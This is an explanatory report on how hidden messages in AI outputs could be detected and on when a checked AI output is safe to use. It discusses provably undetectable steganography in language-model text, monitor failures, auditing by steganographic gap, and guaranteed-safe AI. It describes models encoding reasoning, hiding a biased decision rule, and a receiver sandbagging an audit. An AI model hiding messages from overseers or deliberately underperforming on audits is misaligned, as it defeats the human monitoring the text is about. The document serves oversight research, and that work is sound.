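Researchers call a scheme with *D* = 0 perfectly secure. Wang and Moulin knew of a few such schemes, but the number of bits they could hide per piece of text shrank towards zero as the text grew. Wang and Moulin proved that much higher rates are possible when the pieces are independent of one another. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect security to covers in which each piece depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The number of hidden bits per piece then approaches the entropy of the cover, which is about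 1.9 bits per name for the variable names.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, removed the restriction to particular kinds of cover. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the text, meaning a joint distribution in which each keeps its original distribution. The encrypted message still looks like random bits and the text still looks like ordinary output, but the two can vary together. In the incident-routing example, the leaky sender's messages looked just like the honest sender's for the same reason.

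Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method for hiding messages with a language model (GPT-2), a speech model and an image model. The measured difference between outputs with hidden messages and the model's ordinary outputs was about as small as the precision of computer arithmetic allows. The difference was many orders of magnitude larger for three less secure methods, which also generally hid fewer bits per step. A sender therefore doesn't have to hide less information to become harder to detect.

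The proof assumes that everyone involved knows the exact cover distribution, that the sender and receiver already share a secret key, and that the observer reads the text without changing it. The method sometimes makes decoding errors, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes it as too slow for practical use with a language model's full vocabulary. Tailor and colleagues also cite work from 2026 that detected traces of limited numerical precision in programs based on provably secure methods. A detector may therefore catch a flawed program even when the underlying mathematics is sound.

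### Security against any feasible test

Cachin's definition allows the detector unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues gave a weaker definition, based on a game played by a warden with limited time:

1. The warden draws as many innocent texts as it likes from the channel.
2. It then receives texts from a source that is either the ordinary channel or a program that hides messages. It can choose the messages itself.
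3. It guesses which source it has.

The warden's advantage is

|Pr(it guesses "hidden" when the program hides messages) − Pr(it guesses "hidden" when nothing does)|.

The scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key length *k*. "Negligible" means that for every power *c*, the advantage is smaller than 1/*k*ᶜ once *k* is large enough.

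Hopper and colleagues prove that such schemes exist if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the unproved assumption that they exist. The main result covers every channel in which each possible next block of text has a probability below one half. The sender needs only samples from the channel, not a formula for its distribution, but must draw them perfectly. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human may be unable to produce independent samples, and that a real warden would exploit this. Independent sampling is much easier with a language model, because a program can run the model repeatedly from the same point.

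*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) proves a similar result for model responses. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish responses that carry messages from the model's ordinary ones, even if the tester chooses the prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. The receiver needs the key but not the prompt. The hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the response. In one example, an email that Llama 2 wrote to a professor hid the user's initials in 10 bits. Zamir also points out that a model without an internet connection could leak internal information to whoever later reads its answers.

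A model can hide a message undetectably only if its response contains enough randomness, spread fairly evenly through the text. A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt therefore cannot do this. Editing the response can destroy the message.

Inspecting the text alone must therefore fail when all of these conditions hold:

- innocent outputs vary enough to carry the message;
- the sender controls the random choices and can match the cover distribution;
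- the sender and the receiver share a key that the inspector lacks;
- the inspector has only the text.

A user can try to break one of these conditions. For example, a recorded seed removes the randomness for anyone who can recompute the response. A user can also look for evidence outside the text. When the University of Oxford announced the result on perfect security, it warned that a steganography app on someone's phone could expose them. A record of the programs an AI system ran could expose it in the same way. A model that only writes text would probably struggle to do the calculations perfect security requires, but a model with access to programming tools could run software to do them.

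### When nobody knows the cover distribution

Cachin's definition requires a known cover distribution, which is often unavailable for AI outputs. Anwar and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because collecting innocent examples of a model's reasoning would first require removing the examples with hidden messages, which is what the detector is supposed to do. If a model hides something in every sorting file it writes, comparing one of its files with the others will reveal nothing unusual.

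One proposed method is to look at what the text enables its receiver to do. An auditor chooses a task with known answers and has two agents each do it with and without the suspect text. One agent, the receiver, may be able to decode a hidden message. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

Call the task *X*, its correct answer *Y* and the suspect text *Z*. A utility function *u* scores each response, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a class *V* of agents, let *U*ᵥ(*X*) be the highest average score that any agent in the class can achieve from the task alone, and *U*ᵥ(*X*, *Z*) the highest with the text as well:

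*U*ᵥ(*X*) = max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))] and *U*ᵥ(*X*, *Z*) = max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))],

where E is the average over tasks and *d* ranges over the ways in which agents in the class can respond. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

*I*ᵥ = *U*ᵥ(*X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵥ(*X*).

Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on the reader's ability. A hint in French contains no usable information for agents that read only English. Translating the hint can make it usable, even though translation cannot increase the mutual information.

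If *I*ᵣ is the usable information for the receiver and *I*ₛ for the sentinel, the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*ᵣ − *I*ₛ,

and when *I*ᵣ is positive, the normalised gap is

Δ/*I*ᵣ = 1 − *I*ₛ/*I*ᵣ.

Suppose the auditor suspects that comments in a file contain hints for passing difficult programming tests. Without the comments, both agents pass 40% of the tests. With them, the receiver passes 80% and the sentinel 50%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three quarters of the benefit that the receiver gets from the comments.

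The gap can reveal even a perfectly secure message, provided the receiver in the test has the key and uses the message. Its size depends on how much the message helps with the task rather than how long the message is, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap, while a long message that doesn't help produces none.

### Experiments with the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure by controlling how much information was hidden from the sentinel. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on questions from three benchmarks. The receiver saw the original text, while the sentinel saw a version with some words encoded in Rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them encoded. The measure therefore responds to the amount of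 hidden information, although the researchers created the difference by giving the two agents different texts.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models to track a coin through a series of flips, some of them reasoning in code words. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could use those words or "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third learned no code words.

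| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| same model as sentinel | same model as receiver | about 0 |

The sentinel lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps were very different. A sentinel that has half the words can perhaps infer much of the rest from context. The auditor therefore has to measure what the sentinel can do with the text instead of estimating this from the code words it has.

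The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of enciphered reasoning. The model had to write programs containing a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input activates. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with more training, but it was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5, so a newer model is not always the better sentinel. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may be able to partly decode each other's ciphers, or that stricter safeguards limited GPT-5's performance.

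Giving the sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap on the coin task, because the sentinel worked out the code words more often. A paraphraser trained to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers nearly eliminated it. This paraphraser made the information readable to the sentinel too, unlike a rewriter that destroys the message.

An output with a zero gap can still hide something from a human reader. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications from data in which every English applicant had been rejected and every Welsh applicant accepted. The researchers trained it to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively without mentioning nationality. The model learned to predict about 90% of the decisions, while the supposed rule, that income should exceed expenses, predicted 70%.

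An untrained sentinel predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. Neither could tell an applicant's nationality from the summary. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone of the summaries openly reveals the decision. But a loan officer might still absorb the bias without noticing it. They suggest using human readers, or a model of human understanding, as the sentinel when the aim is to find what people miss.

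The result can also change with further training. In earlier research with this set-up, a model first used tone that anyone could read. After substantially more training, it switched to a private code that the untrained model could read less well.

### When the gap is hard to use

The method requires a trusted sentinel about as capable as the receiver. A weaker sentinel may miss information that the sender never meant to hide. It also starts from a lower score, so it may benefit more from ordinary reasoning, which can make the gap negative. This happened when Qwen2.5-3B was the sentinel for the 14-billion-parameter model and few words were enciphered. Trying several sentinels helps because a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a hidden message. Such sentinels may not exist when the suspect system is the most capable one available.

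The auditor also has to choose a task that the hidden message helps with. Anwar and colleagues enciphered solutions to mathematics problems with Rot13, which leaves digits unchanged, so the sentinel could still predict the answers and the gap stayed near zero. They also inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the solutions. When the task was to find those remarks, the gap rose sharply with the same encoding. An auditor who measured the gap only on predicting the answers would have missed the remarks.

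Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks based on known threats. For the sorting file, an auditor could test whether the comments help another model guess confidential details from the original request. But a message with instructions for how the model should behave next year might not affect the results of any of those tasks.

The receiver could also hide its ability by answering badly on purpose. Ignoring the text completely would look suspicious, so it would have to do about as well as the sentinel, which is harder if the sentinel's identity is secret. The auditor also needs a copy of the receiver and a way to test its response without risking irreversible harm. For example, an auditor can test a model that will maintain the sorting routine, but not a stranger who downloads the routine from a public repository.

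Anthropic uses a related method to look for encoded reasoning. It fine-tunes one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version, then compares their performance. If the first does better, the original may have contained something that paraphrasing removed. Anwar and colleagues point out that the test could miss a message that survives paraphrasing or uses a code the base model fails to learn. The paraphraser might also delete a useful step, which could create a difference even if there were no hidden message.

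### Asking an AI judge

Showing the text to another model and asking whether it looks suspicious takes fewer resources. Tailor and colleagues gave an AI monitor each task and answer, but not the hidden message or the rule for encoding it. The monitor rated how unusual each answer looked on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these scores with those for ordinary answers from the same model to the same tasks.

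Each result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with a message scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.99) for Gemini texts that hid a message in the lengths of words, but only 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) for those that used the initial letters of words. Gemini had received the same encoding instruction for both groups.

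Awkward wording in some passages helps explain the high score. One passage that hides the phrase "serene lakes" in its word lengths ends "with few bad weeks from work stops now", which would seem odd even to a reader who didn't know it contained a message. The two groups had partly different topics, so the type of pattern may not explain the whole difference between their scores.

Judges of this kind detect strangeness, so they miss messages hidden in natural prose and can flag harmless quirks left by training. The theorems on undetectability also apply to a judge that sees only the text. Its AUC against a perfectly secure message would be 0.5, however capable it was.

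### Checking the sender and the receiver separately

Tailor and colleagues asked models to decode hidden messages and also searched the texts with a fixed program. The search let them check whether a text contained the message separately from whether the receiver could read it, while a simple recovery test checks both at once.

Of the 4,821 messages the models recovered, 946 did not appear in plain view or in any pattern the program could check. The models may have read an unknown pattern or partly guessed the message. Tailor and colleagues therefore leave these cases unresolved and don't treat a failed search as proof that a message is absent.

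The list of patterns also changed which model appeared best at hiding messages. With the original list, the program verified messages in 49.4% of GPT's texts and 42.8% of Gemini's, which put Gemini last. When the researchers added six patterns they had noticed in the texts and checked the same texts again, Gemini rose to 71.0% and GPT only to 49.8%.

The researchers gave GPT and Claude 72 texts and told them where to look for the hidden symbols and how to extract them. GPT extracted the right symbols from 29 texts and Claude from 31. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols instead, GPT rebuilt all 72 messages and Claude rebuilt 56. For these models, extracting the symbols was usually harder than rebuilding the messages from them.

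If a receiver recovers fewer hidden messages after the text is paraphrased, the paraphrasing may have removed them or only made them harder for that receiver to read. Tests of rewriting have to distinguish these two cases. Tailor and colleagues recommend checking both the text and the receiver before and after applying a countermeasure.

The search program knew what message to look for, which a user normally doesn't. But a user who knows which secrets the system had access to can search for them in a similar way. This works better for long secrets. If a program tries 1,000 independent patterns and each produces a random 10-bit string, it has about a 62% chance of finding any particular 10-bit secret by accident. A chance match with a 53-bit payment card number would be extremely unlikely.

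### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a hidden message. A detector catches 95% of these messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent outputs. The results for a million outputs are:

| | Outputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a hidden message | 100 | 95 |
| Without one | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, finding one real message would take almost 18 hours on average. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, about a hundredth of its current rate.

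A second detector could check only the outputs that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the outputs flagged by both would contain a message. Two AI judges reading the same prose would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. Testing what the text enables may be a better second check, because it doesn't depend on how the text looks.

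The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often ordinary AI outputs contain hidden messages. If other evidence put the chance at one in ten, perhaps because the output came from a compromised server, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be right. If the messages were perfectly secure, the detector would catch only 1% of them, the same percentage of ordinary outputs that it flags by mistake, so an alarm would not change the chance that an output contains a hidden message.

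## Deciding whether a checked output may be used

A search that finds nothing in the sorting file is only weak evidence that the file has no hidden message, because it would miss a well-hidden one. The user still has to choose whether to run the file or discard it, and the best evidence available is that the file passed a check. Researchers disagree about how much a passed check can justify, especially when the output affects anything outside a computer.

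### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee wherever failure would be dangerous. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Steve Omohundro. The guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
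- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the sorting routine, the world model is the definition of the programming language, the specification is the two conditions on the returned list, and the verifier is the proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this structure to systems that act in the physical world.

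Supporters of mathematical proof argue that an adversary will look for the one input that the testers never tried, so testing is good enough only when nobody is trying to cause a failure. A proof covers every input, and anyone can check it without trusting whoever wrote it, so people could safely use software designed by a hostile system. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark go further, arguing that only mathematical proof could protect people from a powerful adversary.

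According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the two most substantial critiques are an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe physics, biology or human behaviour in symbols accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that adding a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly which harms people fear and whether those harms could happen. He likes formal verification and broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he objects that some papers overstate what formal verification can do.

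One of Hatfield-Dodds's examples is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that a narrower proof would still be useful, for instance that a machine cannot make any pathogen on a given list. That is much more feasible, but an inventive adversary could design a new pathogen, which would pass because it isn't on the list.

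Dickson also describes supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. He is right about the proposal, but the limit holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of serious harm is at most δ when the model is accurate, and the user thinks there is a probability *m* that the model leaves out something important. Then

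P(harm) ≤ δ + *m*.

If δ is one in a million and *m* is 5%, the user can conclude only that the risk is at most about 5%. A better proof that lowered δ to one in a billion would barely change that bound. For the sorting routine, *m* is small because people designed the programming language and can define it precisely. For a drug, *m* may be much larger than δ. The two sides could agree on all of the logic and still disagree about how large *m* is.

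Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove that no specification can fully capture a concept such as harm. He treats harm as a random variable *O* and the specification as a variable *I*, and claims that their mutual information is always less than *H*(*O*) if *H*(*O*) is positive. But mutual information falls short of *H*(*O*) by *H*(*O* | *I*), the uncertainty about harm that remains once someone knows the specification. That is positive only if the specification leaves something out, which is what he set out to prove. A coin toss is a counterexample, because it has an entropy of one bit and a written record of the result captures all of it.

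Young's conclusion may still be true, since nobody has written a complete definition of harm. His practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to build machines with physical limits on their speed, force and reach. Like a circuit breaker, these limits would work whatever the software did.

Monitoring an AI system while it runs is useful even with a safety guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring is one way to discover that the model is wrong. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, and calls the hope of verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible".

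### Judging consequences by inspection

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people cannot inspect the output of a system much smarter than themselves and tell whether its consequences will be good. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. An output has its effects by way of the outside world, which people only partly understand.
2. The system chose the output after considering options that people would not have thought of.
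3. If people could foresee all the effects of whatever the system proposed, it would not be much more capable than they are in that domain.

Checking an output is often easier than producing it. A computer may need only seconds to check a proof that took years to find. This is one reply to Yudkowsky, but it doesn't contradict him, because the checker shows only that the theorem is true, not what people will do after reading the proof.

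A better reply is to limit how the output can affect the world. Someone who receives only "proved" or "not proved" can decide how to respond to each before asking. Yudkowsky's second step is then weak, because the system has almost no choice of what to output.

The guaranteed-safe approach would replace human inspection with a proof about an output's consequences, but those consequences include effects on people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* challenges the claim that the approach can handle systems capable of exploiting human psychology, asking how anyone could model every way a person might react. The commenter also asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with a provably correct and unique answer. The sorting routine shows why that share may be small, since many different programs can return the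 same correct list.

People also use many things whose consequences they cannot work out in advance. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what usually happens to patients. Engineers build safe bridges by following rules drawn from experience. These practices work when the designer wants the drug or the bridge to be safe. A hostile designer could look for a way to make the bridge collapse while following every rule in the engineering handbook.

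Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when a capable adversary has many options and the output affects the world in ways nobody can trace. It is a poor reason to reject a one-bit output, or a program that can only return a list.

### Messages and their receivers

Some people find hidden messages less worrying because a message does nothing until someone or something reads it. They argue that if an outside receiver can read a message, the system that screens outputs can be given the same ability, and could then catch every message that matters.

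The pictures that Fable and Astra exchanged without a shared key fit this argument. The argument fails when the receiver has something the screening system lacks, such as a secret key. A base model shared with the sender can also be enough, without any prior agreement. In the subliminal learning experiments, lists of numbers changed a student that shared the teacher's base model but usually had no effect on unrelated models. A screening system built on an unrelated model could therefore train on the same lists and find nothing.

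A later model may also be more capable than any model available when the user screens the file. If the file is in a public repository, it will still be there when developers collect data to train that later model. The user can't test how a model that doesn't exist yet will respond to the file.

A persuasive explanation can influence a human reader who understands every word and has nothing to decode, just as the tone of the loan summaries conveyed the decision without a code. A screening system might detect the persuasion, but someone would first have to decide how much is acceptable. The argument doesn't apply to a drug either, because the drug affects a patient's body whether or not anyone reads a message in its chemical structure.

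The receiver argument still helps in deciding where a file may go. If the user compiles the sorting routine and deletes the source, no later model can train on that source.

A user who can't remove every receiver can limit how much information gets out over time. At two bits a day, a 53-bit payment card number would take 27 days to leak. A 128-bit encryption key would take 64 days, so replacing the key every week would limit the leak to 14 bits of each key. Neither measure would protect a medical diagnosis that one bit can reveal.

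### What the 2026 theorem proves

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a result about programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. A program is safe if it never performs one particular forbidden operation when run on a fixed input. The result does not prove that certification cannot work, though it can easily be mistaken for such a proof.

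A certifier consists of finite rules and a verifier that always finishes. It certifies a program if there is some finite piece of evidence, called a certificate, that the verifier accepts for that program. The certifier is sound if every program it certifies is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound certifier leaves some safe program uncertified. One proof goes as follows:

1. Take any sound certifier and write a program *q* that searches through all possible certificates for one that certifies *q* itself. If *q* finds one, it performs the forbidden operation. A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own code in this way.
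2. Suppose the certifier did certify *q*. Then *q* would eventually find the certificate and perform the forbidden operation, so the certifier would have certified an unsafe program. A sound certifier cannot do that.
3. So there is no such certificate. The program *q* searches forever without performing the forbidden operation, which makes it safe but uncertified.

The certifier misses infinitely many safe programs, and *q* is not much longer than the certifier's own verifier. Other examples don't refer to themselves. One checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true.

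A sound certifier, by definition, never approves an unsafe program, but the theorem means that its user has to do without some safe ones. A harmful program can be approved only if the certifier is not sound, for instance because of a fault in the trusted base, or if the harm is something other than the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that the forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

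The theorem does refute one argument for the guaranteed-safe approach. Some supporters cite Gödel's completeness theorem to claim that every safe system has a proof of its safety. But if the certifier accepts exactly those programs that have a safety proof in some sound formal system, then *q* is safe and has no safety proof in that system. The completeness theorem guarantees proofs only of statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms, and a statement can be true of the ordinary numbers without holding in every such structure.

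Confidentiality is harder to certify than safety. Pérez-Acle considers the requirement that a program publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, ignoring timing. Someone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the forbidden operation, but no procedure can eventually identify every program that leaks the secret. Suppose the program has published a 0 for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other. The second run may never publish anything, which would reveal the secret, or it may just be slow.

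### Certifying only what someone designed to be verifiable

The natural reply to the theorem is that nobody needs to certify *q*. A user can ask for programs written in a way that makes them easy to verify, and reject the rest. Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let *P* be the set of safe programs, *O* the programs that the user needs to accept, and *A* the programs that the certifier accepts. The certifier does its job if

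*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

It can then ignore every safe program outside *O*. Similarly, the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating-system kernel, rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some safe ones. The programmer can rewrite a rejected program until it passes.

This reply seems right for the sorting routine. The user can require the AI system to supply a proof, so the checker never has to find one, and the user loses little by discarding a routine that has no acceptable proof. Programs like *q* also seem rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and compared the results of short test runs with the correct answer wherever a separate method could establish it. Runs of 128 steps missed none of the unsafe programs. But results from such short random programs are weak evidence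 about programs written by a capable and possibly hostile AI system.

The user can also set a time limit and run the program in isolation to see whether it performs the forbidden operation within that limit, so this question is always decidable. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as running them would take.

The reply works less well for AI systems themselves. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has billions of numerical weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Developers can design a sorting routine to be verifiable, but nobody knows how to do the same for a large language model without giving up most of what makes it useful. People may therefore have strong guarantees about a piece of code but only weak evidence about the AI system that wrote it.

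### Three decisions

Passing a check is enough to justify using an output if the check rules out every harm the user fears. The user has to prevent any remaining harms another way or be able to tolerate them. The table applies this to a theorem, the sorting routine and a drug.

| | Theorem of which only the truth is needed | Sorting routine in production | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was checked | a formal proof of the statement | both conditions on the returned list, for every input | predicted binding to a target, and a list of known hazards |
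| What choice remains | at most one bit, if the user chose the statement | the sorting method, its details and its running time | which molecule to propose, out of all that would pass |
| Who receives it | a person who sees "proved" or "not proved" | the compiler, the server, engineers and anyone who can time it | patients and the chemists who make it |
| Can its use be undone? | usually | the routine can be replaced, but leaked data cannot be recalled | not for people who have taken it |
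| Decision | accept | accept in a confined process | do not prescribe; consider it for testing |

#### A theorem from OpenAI's release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the cause was a sign error in a proof and that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more worried about those without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

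Suppose an engineer needs to know only whether one of these theorems is true. If it has no Lean proof, the engineer should treat it as a conjecture until experts have checked it. If it has one, the engineer still has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the theorem they need. This can be much quicker than reading the proof. For example, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document in August, each with a formal proof that a machine can check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

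OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, included a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the one in the paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can accept two different proofs, but not a mistake in the formal statement.

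The engineer should then run the proof through an up-to-date version of Lean and at least one independent checker, and use the theorem if all of them accept it. The decision is usually reversible, since people can stop relying on a theorem that turns out to be false. An exception is a theorem used to justify a new encryption method. If the theorem were false, an attacker who had recorded the encrypted messages could still read them later.

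The limit of one bit applies only if the engineer chose the statement before seeing the results. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. There are about 2¹⁷⁸⁰ ways to choose 372 problems out of 4,000, so the selection could in principle carry about 1,780 bits. Nothing suggests that it does, and the difficulty of the problems probably explains most of the selection. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model also posed some of the questions, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. Someone who browses the collection for interesting theorems therefore lets others, possibly including the model, choose what they see.

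Reading the manuscripts is a separate decision because it exposes the reader to the model's wording. Their publication on GitHub exposes later models to it too. There is no evidence that this model is hostile, so a mathematician who wants to understand a proof has good reason to read it. The case for reading it would be much weaker if investigators had found the same model hiding messages elsewhere.

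#### The sorting routine

Before accepting the routine, the user should test the specification with wrong answers, such as the empty list, and confirm that it allows only one output for each input. The user can then put the source in canonical form, check it again, and run it in a process without access to files or the network. If the routine exceeds a time limit, the user's own program stops it and calls a library routine instead. If the list is confidential, the program should also wait until a fixed time before returning the result, so that the running time reveals nothing about the list.

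The AI system's choice of sorting method can then do little harm in production. A routine that is slow on certain lists will reach the time limit. Any message in the routine's details can reach only people or systems that read the source, so the user should keep the source out of public repositories and training data. A fault in the trusted base could still let an incorrect routine through, so the user should run more than one proof checker and keep testing the returned lists, which takes little computation for sorting.

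These precautions are hard to justify for sorting, because programming languages already come with well-tested sorting routines. The user should use one of those. The precautions make more sense for a routine that no library provides, such as a faster method for an unusual kind of data.

#### A drug

Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule, and a program confirms that it should bind to the intended protein and doesn't resemble any known poison. The program has checked a prediction about the molecule but not what the molecule does in a human body. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. Even if only one in 10²⁰ passed the check, the system could choose among 10⁴⁰ of them, which gives it about 133 bits of choice. It could pick one with a harmful effect that the check doesn't cover. Even if the system doesn't favor harmful molecules, Christiano's warning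 applies, because most of the molecules that pass might be harmful.

The usual answer is to test the drug in stages, on cells, then animals, then small groups of people, then larger ones. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A drug taken by ten million people could still cause that reaction in nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation assumes that the reaction would appear during the trial and that later patients resemble the participants. A hostile designer could choose a molecule that causes harm only after ten years, or only in combination with a common medicine that the trial excluded.

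The decision therefore depends on what the user believes about the AI system. If there is no sign that the system is hostile, the molecule can enter the same trials as one proposed by a chemist, with longer follow-up because nobody fully understands why the system chose it. If the system may be hostile and is much more capable than the people checking its work, the user should reject the molecule even if it succeeds in a trial.

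The user could instead ask such a system to choose from 1,000 drugs that doctors have prescribed for decades. This limits the choice to about 10 bits of information, and the drugs' long-term effects are already fairly well known. Doctors would still have to test whether the chosen drug works for the new disease.

Some physical designs are unsuitable even for a small trial. If an AI system proposed an engineered virus that could spread from person to person, ending the trial would not keep it from spreading, so the user should reject the design even if it passed every check.
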